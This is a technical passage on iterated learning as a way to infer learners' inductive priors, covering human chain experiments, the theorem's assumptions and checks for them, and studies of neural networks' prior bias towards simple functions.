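Each learner must pick its hypothesis by sampling from the posterior. A chain of maximisers can settle somewhere other than the prior.

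Finally, the chain must be able to reach every hypothesis that has some prior probability. Suppose that A always produced "a" and B always produced "b". Each learner could then identify its predecessor's hypothesis with certainty and would adopt it, so the chain would never leave its starting hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish show that with two languages, any overlap between them or any noise in production is enough to prevent this.

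In many tasks, each data point pairs an input with an output, such as a meaning with an utterance. The researcher can still choose the inputs, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the learner's hypothesis. In the 2005 version of the proof, the inputs come from the outside world and the learner supplies only the outputs. If outside data also supply some of the outputs, the theorem no longer applies.

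### Tests on people

These conditions are demanding, and nobody knows in advance whether people meet them. Psychologists therefore tested the method on tasks where earlier research had shown what people find easy to learn.

In a function-learning experiment, 288 psychology students learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each student trained on 50 pairs with feedback, then answered 50 test questions without it. The students formed 32 chains of nine, and each student's test answers became the training pairs for the next student in the chain. The first student in each chain trained on a rising straight line, a falling one, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, with eight chains for each. Earlier experiments had found that people learn rising straight lines most easily.

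Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of those had started with one, which shows only that a rising line survives transmission. The other 24 chains started with something else, and 20 of them changed to a rising line, which is better evidence. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one never settled. A prior that gives most of its probability to rising lines and some to falling ones would produce roughly these results. But 32 chains of nine students are too few to estimate how much probability the prior gives each kind of function.

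*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* raises a question about what the chains in that experiment measured. Rising lines may come to dominate the chains because they are easy to store in memory, or because people guess a rising line when they can't remember what they saw. The method would be right to attribute the preference to the learner in either case, but explaining why people have it would require separating the two causes.

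Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, ran a test that allowed numerical predictions. They used drawings of eight kinds of amoebae, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" was any set of four kinds, so there were 70 possible species. These fall into six types according to their logical structure. In Type I, a single feature decides membership; for example, all the amoebae with round nuclei belong. Type II needs two features, and Types III, IV and V follow a one-feature rule with an exception. In Type VI, any two members have exactly one feature in common. Experiments since 1961 had found Type I the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, and finally Type VI.

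On each trial, a participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 displayed species that contained both. The computer then drew two members at random from the chosen species and showed them the next time that chain came up. Each participant completed six chains of ten generations, one starting from each type. The same person was therefore every learner in a chain, which makes it more plausible that the learners shared a prior. Control trials, mixed in with the others, used examples from species chosen at random.

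All the species were the same size, so the two examples were equally probable under every species participants could choose, and a sampler's choices would depend only on the prior. Griffiths and colleagues therefore estimated the prior from how often participants chose each option. They then calculated how the chains should change from generation to generation and compared the result with the observed chains. A second experiment repeated the procedure with three examples, which left only five species to choose from.

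| Type | Number of species | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples | Prior per species, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.115 |
| II | 6 | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.023 |
| III | 24 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| IV | 8 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| V | 24 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| VI | 2 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.020 |

With two examples, the proportions settled within two or three generations, whichever type a chain had started from. The correlation between the predicted and observed proportions was 0.997. With three examples it was 0.992, but the chains changed more slowly, as the theory predicts. After ten generations, Type I was still becoming more common, and chains from different starting types still differed. The two experiments nevertheless gave similar estimates of the prior, because the estimates came from individual choices and didn't require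 the chains to have settled.

The correlations are slightly less impressive than they look. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same participants whose chains it then predicted, although they didn't adjust it to fit the changes over time. They also left out 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because the fitted model classified them as answering at random. In the second experiment they left out only 9 of 73 and got similar results.

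The comparison with earlier research is more independent, and it mostly supports the method. Type I was the most probable by a wide margin, followed by Type II. The exception is Type VI, which earlier research suggests should be the least probable. Each Type VI species was instead about six times as probable as a Type V species and nearly as probable as a Type II species. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because their participants, unlike earlier ones, didn't have to memorise examples. They could see all the options on the screen, where the symmetry of Type VI may have stood out. If so, the recovered prior is specific to the task and the way it was presented, and may not carry over to a task with different memory demands.

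In a longer 2008 article, the same researchers also ran chains in which each person's choice determined the examples for the next person. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes this design and points out that it relies on people sharing a prior. The evidence on whether people are similar enough is mixed. According to *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, at least one iterated-learning study found largely the same biases within and between people, but in the paper's own memory experiment, errors were significantly more alike within a person than between people.

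Later work applied the method to richer material. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) gave participants labelled examples from invented systems of colour words and asked them to classify other colours. As the systems passed along the chains, they became more like the colour systems of real languages. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence that the chains recovered a prior, because factors other than learning also influence real colour vocabularies.

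### Setting up a chain

Before starting, a researcher has to decide what counts as a hypothesis. In the amoeba experiments, participants chose from a list, so the researchers could see the hypothesis on every trial. But the recovered prior covered only the 70 species listed, which included none with three or five members. In the bar experiment, the researchers saw only answers, so they could observe the distribution of the data but had to infer the hypotheses. Some hypotheses can't be distinguished by any data. In the language simulation, four of the 256 unrestricted languages made the same predictions as the four compositional ones, so dividing the probability between them required a model of the prior.

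A reported result also depends on how the hypotheses are grouped. In the table, Type V has a higher total prior than Type VI, but it contains twelve times as many species. Learners therefore prefer Type V as a group, but they do not prefer an individual Type V species to an individual Type VI species.

Each learner should usually receive few data points, because this makes the chain move faster. In the two-hypothesis example, a learner with no data would draw directly from the prior, so no chain would be needed. But people can't always report their biases when asked, and an untrained network has no learned rule. With a small training set, the learner has to do the task, but its bias can still affect the result. A complete data set can stop the chain. If participants had seen all four members of a species, only one option would have fitted, and every chain would have stayed where it began.

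More chains give a more precise estimate. With 100 independent chains that have all settled, A's share of the final generation would have a standard error of about 0.046, so an estimate of 0.70 could easily be off by 0.09. A single long chain can also supply many draws, but each adds less information because neighbouring generations tend to hold the same hypothesis. In the example, 1,000 generations of a settled chain are equivalent to about 514 independent draws when each learner receives one data point, and to only about 28 when each receives ten.

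The chains should start from widely different hypotheses, including some that the learner is unlikely to favour, because chains that change slowly can look as if they have settled. Suppose a researcher runs the ten-data-point version of the example and starts every chain at A. After five generations, 93% of the chains still hold A, and the figure is falling by only about one percentage point per generation. The researcher could easily take the prior for A to be about 0.93, but could see the mistake from chains started at B, since only 17% of them would hold A at that point.

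This comparison is also a good test of convergence. The researcher groups the chains by starting point and checks whether the hypotheses occur in the same proportions in each group. In the version with one data point, the difference between chains started at A and at B falls from 1 to 0.32, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01 over four generations. A steady average across all the chains isn't enough to show convergence, because the average can be steady while the groups are still far apart.

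When there are only a few hypotheses and researchers can see which one each learner holds, they can estimate the stationary distribution before the chains settle. They count how often learners move from each hypothesis to each of the others, estimate the transition probabilities from those counts, and calculate the stationary distribution from the probabilities. With two hypotheses, the calculation is the same division that gave 0.70 earlier. The estimate still needs enough moves in both directions, which is another reason to keep the data per generation small. With ten data points, a chain that holds A moves to B only about once in 60 generations.

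## Checking the assumptions that iterated learning needs

If one of the convergence theorem's assumptions is false, a chain usually still settles, but the end point alone doesn't show that it isn't the prior.

Changing the amount of data per generation exposes most failures of these assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the change affects how fast the chain converges but not its end point. If the end point changes, at least one assumption is false, though the check doesn't show which one.

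### Learners that maximise

In the previous section's example, the datum is "a" with probability 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.2 under hypothesis B. Suppose each learner instead picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior. A learner that receives "a" then picks A if A's prior is above 0.2, and a learner that receives "b" picks A only if A's prior is above 0.8. So for every prior between 0.2 and 0.8, learners pick A after "a" and B after "b". The chain then switches hypotheses with probability 0.2 at each step, whichever hypothesis it is on, and A's share settles at 0.5. If A's prior is above 0.8, every learner picks A whatever it receives, and A's share is 1.

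A prior of 0.79 therefore looks like no bias at all, while a prior of 0.81 looks like certainty. Adding a second data point changes the result again. If the learner receives one "a" and one "b", the likelihoods are equal, so even a very slight prior preference determines which hypothesis the learner chooses.

| Prior of A | Samplers | Maximisers, one data point | Maximisers, two data points |
|---|---|---|---|
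| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last entry equals the prior only by coincidence.

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found both effects with three hypotheses whose priors were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Maximisers that passed on one data point settled at a third for each hypothesis, which hid the prior completely. With two data points they settled at 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. (The caption to these results names likelihoods under which a maximiser receiving one data point would always choose the first hypothesis. The numbers fit the sharper likelihoods used elsewhere in the paper, 0.8 for each hypothesis's own datum and 0.1 for the other two.)

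Exaggeration matters to linguists because it means that a nearly universal feature of languages need not reflect a strong bias in the people who learn them. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) argued that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) gives the numbers for a small case, in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as English verbs fall into classes by how they form the past tense. Of the 256 possible languages, four are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. Under the prior, each of these was only 1.7 times as probable as a language that used a different class for every meaning, and the four together had a probability of about 2.3%. In chains of maximisers, their combined share rose to 58% when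 each learner received ten examples and to 84% when each received three.

Dowman and colleagues also found that the strength of the prior often did not affect the outcome, which depended mostly on how the prior ranked the languages. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that, if this is true of human learners, the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it appears across languages.

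Learners can also fall between the two extremes. Kirby and colleagues describe a family of learners that raise each posterior probability to a power r, rescale the results to add up to 1, and sample from them. With r = 1 this is a sampler, and as r grows it approaches a maximiser. For a prior of 0.7, the two-hypothesis chain gives:

| r | End point, one data point | End point, two data points |
|---|---|---|
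| 1 (sampler) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Maximiser | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With one data point, the chain slightly exaggerates the bias at r = 2 but hides it at higher values of r, so it isn't safe to correct a result by assuming that maximising exaggerates the prior.

A better correction uses individual choices. In this example, the odds of picking A after "a" are 16ʳ times the odds after "b", so the ratio of the two measured odds gives r. The product of the two odds is the prior odds raised to the power 2r, so knowing r gives the prior. This calculation assumes that the learner uses the true likelihood, and it fails for a pure maximiser. Maximisers with priors of 0.3 and 0.7 make the same choices after any one datum, so no analysis of a one-datum chain can distinguish them.

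An experimenter can find out whether a learner samples by presenting the same ambiguous data several times. The answers will vary if the learner samples, but not if it maximises or is a language model set to give its most probable answer. With people, the repetitions have to be far enough apart that participants don't remember their last answer. Testing many people once each doesn't show whether they sample, because maximisers with different priors will also disagree.

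In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment with the two bars and found that some participants hedged between two possible relationships. This looks like sampling, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those participants were sampling from all the hypotheses or only from the few they thought most likely.

### Learners with different priors

When learners have different priors, the chain often doesn't settle at the average of those priors, as Navarro, Perfors and colleagues showed in *When extremists win*. In one simulation, each learner heard ten sentences, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten new sentences. Half the learners had a weak Beta(2, 1) prior, so before hearing any sentences they expected the rule to apply 67% of the time. The other half had a strong Beta(1, 10) prior and expected 9%. The average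 of the two expectations is 38%, but the chain settled at 27%.

The formula for the coin learners explains this figure. Each learner moves from the share it hears towards its own prior mean by a fraction w = (a + b) ÷ (a + b + n), which is 0.23 for the weak learners here and 0.52 for the strong ones. The chain's average stops changing when the two pulls cancel, which happens at

(0.23 × 0.67 + 0.52 × 0.09) ÷ (0.23 + 0.52) = 0.27

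Each kind of learner therefore counts in proportion to w. With one sentence per generation, the two values of w are closer together (0.75 and 0.92), and the chain settles at 35%, near the simple average. With 100 sentences, it settles at 22%. Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general simulation: learners with strong biases had more influence when more data was passed on. The formula gives only the average. In their simulation, the full distribution of answers also didn't resemble a mixture of the two priors.

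A small minority of strongly biased learners can raise the rule's share well above the average prior. When 95% of learners had a flat prior and 5% had a Beta(100, 1) prior, which strongly favours the rule, the rule's share rose to almost 80%, although the average prior was only about 52%. When the learners were maximisers instead of samplers, the share approached 100%, because a maximiser with a flat prior reproduces whatever share it hears and so does not counteract the minority's bias.

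Mixing learners with different priors doesn't always shift the average. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that mixed groups of samplers settled at the average of what each kind would have reached alone. Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the learners having equally strong priors in different directions. Mixing can also distort one measured bias and leave another nearly intact in the same chain. In a simulated sorting task, it barely changed the measured preference for putting similar items together but greatly changed the measured preference for unequal group sizes.

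Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea on people, by asking who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election. Participants chose among four politicians after hearing a random recommendation from a well-informed but tipsy friend. Most American participants (60%) took the advice. The Australians mostly ignored it and chose Malcolm Turnbull 58% of the time. The researchers then built chains by using each answer as the advice for another participant. Turnbull became the most common answer with only 10–20% of the chain made up of Australians.

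In chains made up only of Americans, participants chose Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, 42% of the time, but a separate group of Americans who stated their probabilities directly gave him 23%. Participants in the chains may have differed among themselves, weighed the advice wrongly, or chosen the most probable answer instead of sampling answers in proportion to their probability. The chain data alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the gap would have gone unnoticed without the direct question.

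An experimenter can check whether people's priors differ by giving many people the same data and comparing their answers, or by running a separate chain within each person, as in the amoeba experiment. Agreement late in a shared chain is weak evidence that the learners share a prior. In the grammar simulation, the weak learners produced the rule 36% of the time, about half as often as they would have in a chain of their own, because the strong learners had shaped what they heard.

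### Learning from several people at once

Even if every learner has the same prior, the theorem can fail when learners receive data from several people. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated an infinitely large population with two grammars, in which each speaker produced the other grammar's utterance 5% of the time. Grammar 1 had a prior of 0.6, and half the population used it at the start. The table shows Grammar 1's final share of the population when each utterance a learner heard could come from a different speaker.

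| Utterances heard | Final share of grammar 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.998 |

Each learner assumed that everything it heard came from a single grammar. If two utterances fit grammar 1 and one fits grammar 2, the evidence favours grammar 1 by 19 to 1, even though the utterances split only 2 to 1. Whichever grammar is more common therefore gains learners in each generation until it dominates. More data increased this exaggeration of the majority, whereas in the maximisers' language example less data increased the exaggeration.

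The winner also depended on the starting point. With three utterances, grammar 1 took over if its initial share was above about 0.45, and otherwise grammar 2 did. Chains with different starts can therefore end with different grammars. An experimenter could mistake this for slow convergence, but running the chains longer won't bring them together. In the laboratory, experimenters can easily avoid the problem by giving each participant data from only one predecessor. Smith suggests that the theorem might also hold if learners allowed for their data coming from several people with different grammars.

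### Structure in the world

The experimenter or the world determines which things people talk about. The standard theorem allows this as long as a learner's hypothesis about the language doesn't affect which inputs it expects. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped that restriction. For example, a language with separate words for large and small objects might lead a learner to expect that objects come in two distinct sizes. Seeing the objects would then be evidence about the language, even before anyone named them.

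Let Q(x) be the probability that the world presents a set of events x, and let P(h | x) be the learner's posterior for a language after seeing those events but hearing no words. Perfors and Navarro show that the chain then settles at approximately

long-run probability of h ≈ Σ P(h | x) × Q(x)

where the sum runs over the possible sets of events. This is the learner's posterior given the events, averaged over what the world presents. If the events say nothing about the language, P(h | x) is simply the prior and the original theorem returns.

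Suppose A has a prior of 0.7. Learners expect an event 80% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B, and it actually happens 20% of the time. The formula gives A a long-run share of 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.48, well below the prior.

The result is approximate because the proof assumes that the events each learner sees lead to about the same posterior as the average over all possible events. Perfors and Navarro call this a relatively weak assumption, but it is doubtful when learners see only a few events. If each learner in the example sees one event and one word, and the word is as informative as "a" and "b" were before, the exact share is 0.50. The approximation is still good enough here to show that the chain will not converge to the prior.

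In their experiment, participants learned made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade. In one condition the sizes fell into two clusters, in another the shades did, and in a control condition both varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, and the first person in each chain learned a different random word for every square. The researchers scored how closely the final words matched a division by size and a division by shade, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

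| Condition | Match with size | Match with shade |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of sizes | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Two clusters of shades | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Even variation | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The final languages clearly depended on the squares, although there were only two chains per condition. The experiment supports the theorem's explanation less strongly, because people may prefer to give similar things the same name, and changing the squares changes which ones are similar. The prior over ways of dividing the squares would then differ between conditions, and each chain could be recovering its own prior correctly. Under either explanation, someone who ran only the size condition might wrongly conclude that people have a general preference for naming things by size. Running chains with different sets of inputs would reveal the mistake.

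### A wrong likelihood

The theorem also fails when learners misjudge how reliable their data are. In the two-hypothesis chain with a prior of 0.7 on A, a datum matches its hypothesis 80% of the time. If learners think the figure is 95%, they follow the data too closely, and A's share settles at 0.59. If they think it is 60%, A's share settles at 0.72.

Navarro and colleagues give the example of a jury taking a straw poll. Each juror sees the previous juror's vote and treats it as separate evidence that is right 90% of the time, although both sat through the same trial. Each juror starts with a 60% belief in the plaintiff's case and samples a verdict from the posterior. A juror who sees a vote for the defendant votes for the plaintiff with probability 0.143, and one who sees a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant with probability 0.069. The plaintiff's long-run share of the votes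 is therefore 0.143 ÷ (0.143 + 0.069) = 0.67, which is higher than the 60% prior even though all the jurors share that prior and sample from the posterior.

A chain can also come close to the prior despite a wrong likelihood. Suppose the full-count and discounting coin learners from earlier are both samplers and pass on ten flips per generation. The full-count learner's chain settles at its prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.15. The discounting learner's chain settles at a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for its prior. A chain would therefore distinguish the two learners.

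An experimenter can check the likelihood by measuring how much learners' answers change when the data change, and comparing this with the change that the true probabilities imply. In the two-hypothesis example, a sampler's odds for A should be 16 times as high after "a" as after "b". For a sampler that treats the data as 95% reliable, the ratio would be 361. A ratio other than 16 could also mean that the learner isn't a sampler, so this check needs independent evidence of how the learner chooses.

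Experimenters can also change the instructions. Ferdinand and Zuidema told one group of participants that some of their training examples were random. They expected chains in this group to settle faster, because less reliable data should give the prior more influence. The chains that settled took an average of 2 generations in this group and 2.4 in the other. However, only four chains settled in one group and five in the other, too few to support a conclusion.

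### Chains that are too slow

A chain may satisfy every other assumption and still stop before reaching its end point. In that experiment, the eight chains without the warning averaged only four participants each, and three of them showed no definite sign of settling.

Griffiths and Kalish describe how to calculate how fast the chain approaches its end point from the table of probabilities of moving between hypotheses. The table's largest eigenvalue (a number that describes how much each step stretches or shrinks a pattern) is always 1, and the second largest in size sets the speed. With two hypotheses, the distance to the end point is multiplied by this second eigenvalue each generation, so the chain is slow if the value is close to 1 and never moves if it is exactly 1.

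Data can't always distinguish these two cases. If 300 generations pass without a move, the chance of moving could still be as high as about 1% per generation.

### Assumptions, symptoms and checks

| Assumption | Symptom if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learners sample from the posterior | The same data always get the same answer, or nearly always; the end point changes with the amount of data | Give the same learner the same ambiguous data several times |
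| Learners share a prior | People answer differently after the same data; adding a few people with strong views moves the end point | Give many people the same data, or run a separate chain within each person |
| Each learner learns from one predecessor | One hypothesis takes over, and which one depends on the start, however long the chain runs | Pass on data from a single learner |
| Hypotheses make no claim about which inputs are likely | The end point changes with the choice of inputs | Run chains with different sets of inputs |
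| Learners use the true likelihood | Answers change too much or too little when the data change | Compare the change in the odds with the change that the true probabilities imply |
| The chain has had time to settle | Chains with different starts are still apart but getting closer | Start from opposite hypotheses, count the moves and pass on less data |

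## Measuring the bias of a network before it is trained

Iterated learning infers a learner's prior from its answers, so a wrong assumption about how the learner chooses those answers can make the inferred prior wrong. Researchers can study a neural network's prior more directly, because its initial weights are usually drawn at random from a distribution they chose. They can draw the weights many times and record what each untrained network computes, since even an untrained network gives an output for every input.

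### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Here a function means a complete table of inputs and outputs, like the true-or-false tables over A, B and C. A network's prior over functions is the probability that random weights produce each table:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] × p(θ) dθ

In this formula, θ stands for all the weights, p(θ) for the distribution of initial weights, and f_θ for the function the network computes with those weights. The bracketed term is 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the share of random networks that compute f, which a researcher can estimate by sampling networks and counting those that do.

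P(f) depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, whether that distribution is a standard random one or was meta-learned from earlier tasks. The optimiser, the objective and the stopping rule don't affect P(f), so it may be only part of the learner's inductive bias.

The training set S enters through the same all-or-nothing likelihood as in the three-input example: P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

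P(f | S) = P(f) ÷ P(S) if f fits every example, and 0 if it doesn't

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set, which is also the chance that a random network fits it without any training. P(S) is the same for every function, so functions with zero training error differ in posterior probability only if their priors differ.

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, A and B, is small enough that its prior over rules can be calculated exactly. Each input is +1 for true and −1 for false. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third weight as a constant, and answers "true" if the sum is positive. All three weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are 16 possible rules. The two constant rules and the four rules that copy or reverse a single input have a prior of 10.8% each. The eight rules of the "and"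 and "or" kind have 4.4% each. The last two, "exactly one input is true" and its opposite, have a prior of zero because no single neuron can compute them.

We now give the neuron two training examples, one in which both inputs and the answer are true, and one in which all three are false. Four rules fit both examples.

| Rule | Prior | Posterior | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
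| Same as B | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| A and B both true | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0 |
| At least one true | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0 |

The posterior column keeps the prior's proportions. The last column shows the result of training the neuron for a very long time by gradient descent, with small steps and the usual classification objective. A and B are equal in both examples, so every step changes their weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights never changes. Meanwhile, the constant shrinks towards zero. When A and B disagree, the neuron then follows whichever input started with the larger weight, and the "and" and "or" rules disappear.

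The optimiser causes the gap between the last two columns, and the size of the gap depends on when training stops. About 30% of random neurons fit both examples before any training. If training stopped as soon as a neuron fit both examples, these neurons would not be trained at all. The functions they compute would keep the posterior's proportions, and at least 9% of all neurons would still compute "and" or "or".

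### The bias towards simple functions

In larger networks, the prior is far more lopsided. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one true-or-false output. Seven inputs combine in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. Yet some functions came up repeatedly in samples of up to ten billion networks with random weights. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

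The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. With 2¹²⁸ functions, the law gives the most common one a probability of about 1.1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few to estimate probabilities much below one in ten billion.

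The common functions were simple ones. The ideal measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces its table, but no procedure can calculate this in general. The researchers instead wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well the string compresses. A string of 128 zeros has low complexity, and an irregular string has high complexity. The probabilities stayed under a bound of the form

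P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound comes from a general argument about simple procedures that turn many possible inputs into fewer outputs. It doesn't prove that a network has a bias, only that the probable functions must be simple if there is one. Nor does it say that every simple function is probable.

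Simplicity also depends on the measure. Several other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, correlated with probability too, but they captured different regularities. The researchers also sampled the labels that a larger convolutional network with random weights gave to 1,000 photographs. Again, labellings were more probable when fewer photographs lay near a boundary between classes.

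A bias of this kind helps only if the rule to be learned is simple. The small network generalised well when its target was simple and badly when the target was complex. P(S), the chance that a random network fits the training set, measures how well the prior suits the data. It also limits the error of a sampler. For m training examples, Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1 ÷ P(S)) + ln(2m ÷ δ)] ÷ (m − 1)

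where ε is the expected error on new examples and δ is the small chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, random networks fit them with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and δ is 5%. The expected error is then at most about 10.5%. If every function were equally probable, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the limit would be 51%, which is no better than guessing.

### Comparing the posterior with trained networks

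To apply this bound to real training, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had to assume, informally, that the optimiser behaves roughly like a sampler. The single neuron shows that this assumption can fail. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it on standard data sets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, calculates each step from a small random batch of training examples.

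The researchers trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks in each setting. Each network started from new random weights, and training normally stopped as soon as a full pass through the data left no training errors. They then recorded each network's yes-or-no answers on a small test set and counted two networks as the same function if all these answers matched. With 100 test images, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

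| Data | Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Odd or even | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | Two groups of garments | Fully connected and convolutional | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb film reviews | Positive or negative | LSTM, a network that reads a text in order | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere measurements | Two classes | Fully connected | 301 | 50 |

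Waiting for random networks to fit 10,000 images by chance would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As a network's layers get wider, its random outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, with correlations that depend on the architecture. For infinitely wide layers and a squared-error objective, known formulas give the distribution of test outputs given the training data. The researchers drew outputs from this distribution and converted each to a yes or no. Cross-entropy, another common objective, required a further approximation.

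The MNIST experiment with the fully connected network used a million samples from each distribution. The two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. In both cases, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior samples and 97.7% of the trained networks. Average test error was 1.61% for the posterior samples and 1.88% for the trained networks. The two estimates also correlated on the other data sets, though generally less tightly.

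The agreement is good evidence that the prior matters a great deal, but it is less precise than it may sound. A factor of ten is small next to 10³⁰ but can still hide real differences. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of its answers on each image. Random and trained networks will therefore give similar probabilities to whole functions if they tend to misclassify the same few images.

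The optimiser and its settings caused smaller differences. Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. With Adam and the cross-entropy objective, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches improved the results, so batch size doesn't have a fixed effect.

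Trained networks matched the posterior samples much less closely when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The networks' test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. Functions found in both groups still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels make the posterior probabilities of different functions less unequal, so other influences on training have more effect. On this account, SGD resembles a posterior sampler only when a few functions have overwhelmingly more posterior probability than the rest.

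They conclude that the prior is the main reason networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. They treat the effects of the optimiser and its settings as a separate question about improving a network that already generalises. Under this division, a twofold change in test error can count as a small effect even if it matters a great deal in practice.

### Changing the prior and predicting the result

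A correlation between random and trained networks doesn't prove that the prior causes good generalisation, since another property of the architecture could be responsible. A stronger test is to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change accordingly. This is difficult with ReLU, the usual activation function, because changing the scale of the initial weights hardly affects the prior.

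Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, because it doesn't have this limitation. Larger initial weights push a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the bias towards simple functions weakens.

The network had ten layers and the same seven true-or-false inputs as before. Its initial weights came from a bell curve whose width setting ranged from 1 to 8, and the researchers estimated the prior for each setting from 100 million random networks. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the width set to 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than networks with the width set to 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random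 among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

At a width of 8, the prior still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's prior shrinks as 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. At a width of 1, the total was nearly the same across levels. If the prior shrank slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions with complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as probable as those with complexity 20.

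To predict the outcome of training, Mingard and colleagues also needed a likelihood that didn't depend on the network. A function that gives the wrong answer on a share ε of all inputs will fit m randomly chosen training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function with one wrong answer in 128 has a 61% chance of fitting. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.1%. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and combined it with the prior:

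P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

They compared this prediction with the complexity of the functions that 1,000 networks learned from different initial weights and training sets. The prediction reproduced the main trends for narrow and wide initial weights, three targets and several training set sizes. The predictions changed little when they averaged over one or fifty functions instead of five.

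This experiment separates the learner from the data unusually well, because the prior comes from untrained networks and the likelihood comes from the target and the number of examples. But the calculation requires knowing the target on every input, and it predicts only how complex the learned function will be. Changing the initial weights can also alter how training proceeds, so worse generalisation at a width of 8 doesn't by itself prove that the prior was responsible. The successful prediction makes that explanation more likely, because it used the prior without any information about the optimiser.

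The researchers then trained fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Wider distributions of initial weights again gave worse generalisation, and on the digits they also shifted the prior towards more complex functions. These tasks were too large for the likelihood calculation, so the results agree with the explanation but don't test its numerical prediction. The researchers also couldn't make the bias towards simplicity much stronger than normal, so they couldn't test whether a stronger bias would help or would make complex targets too hard to learn.

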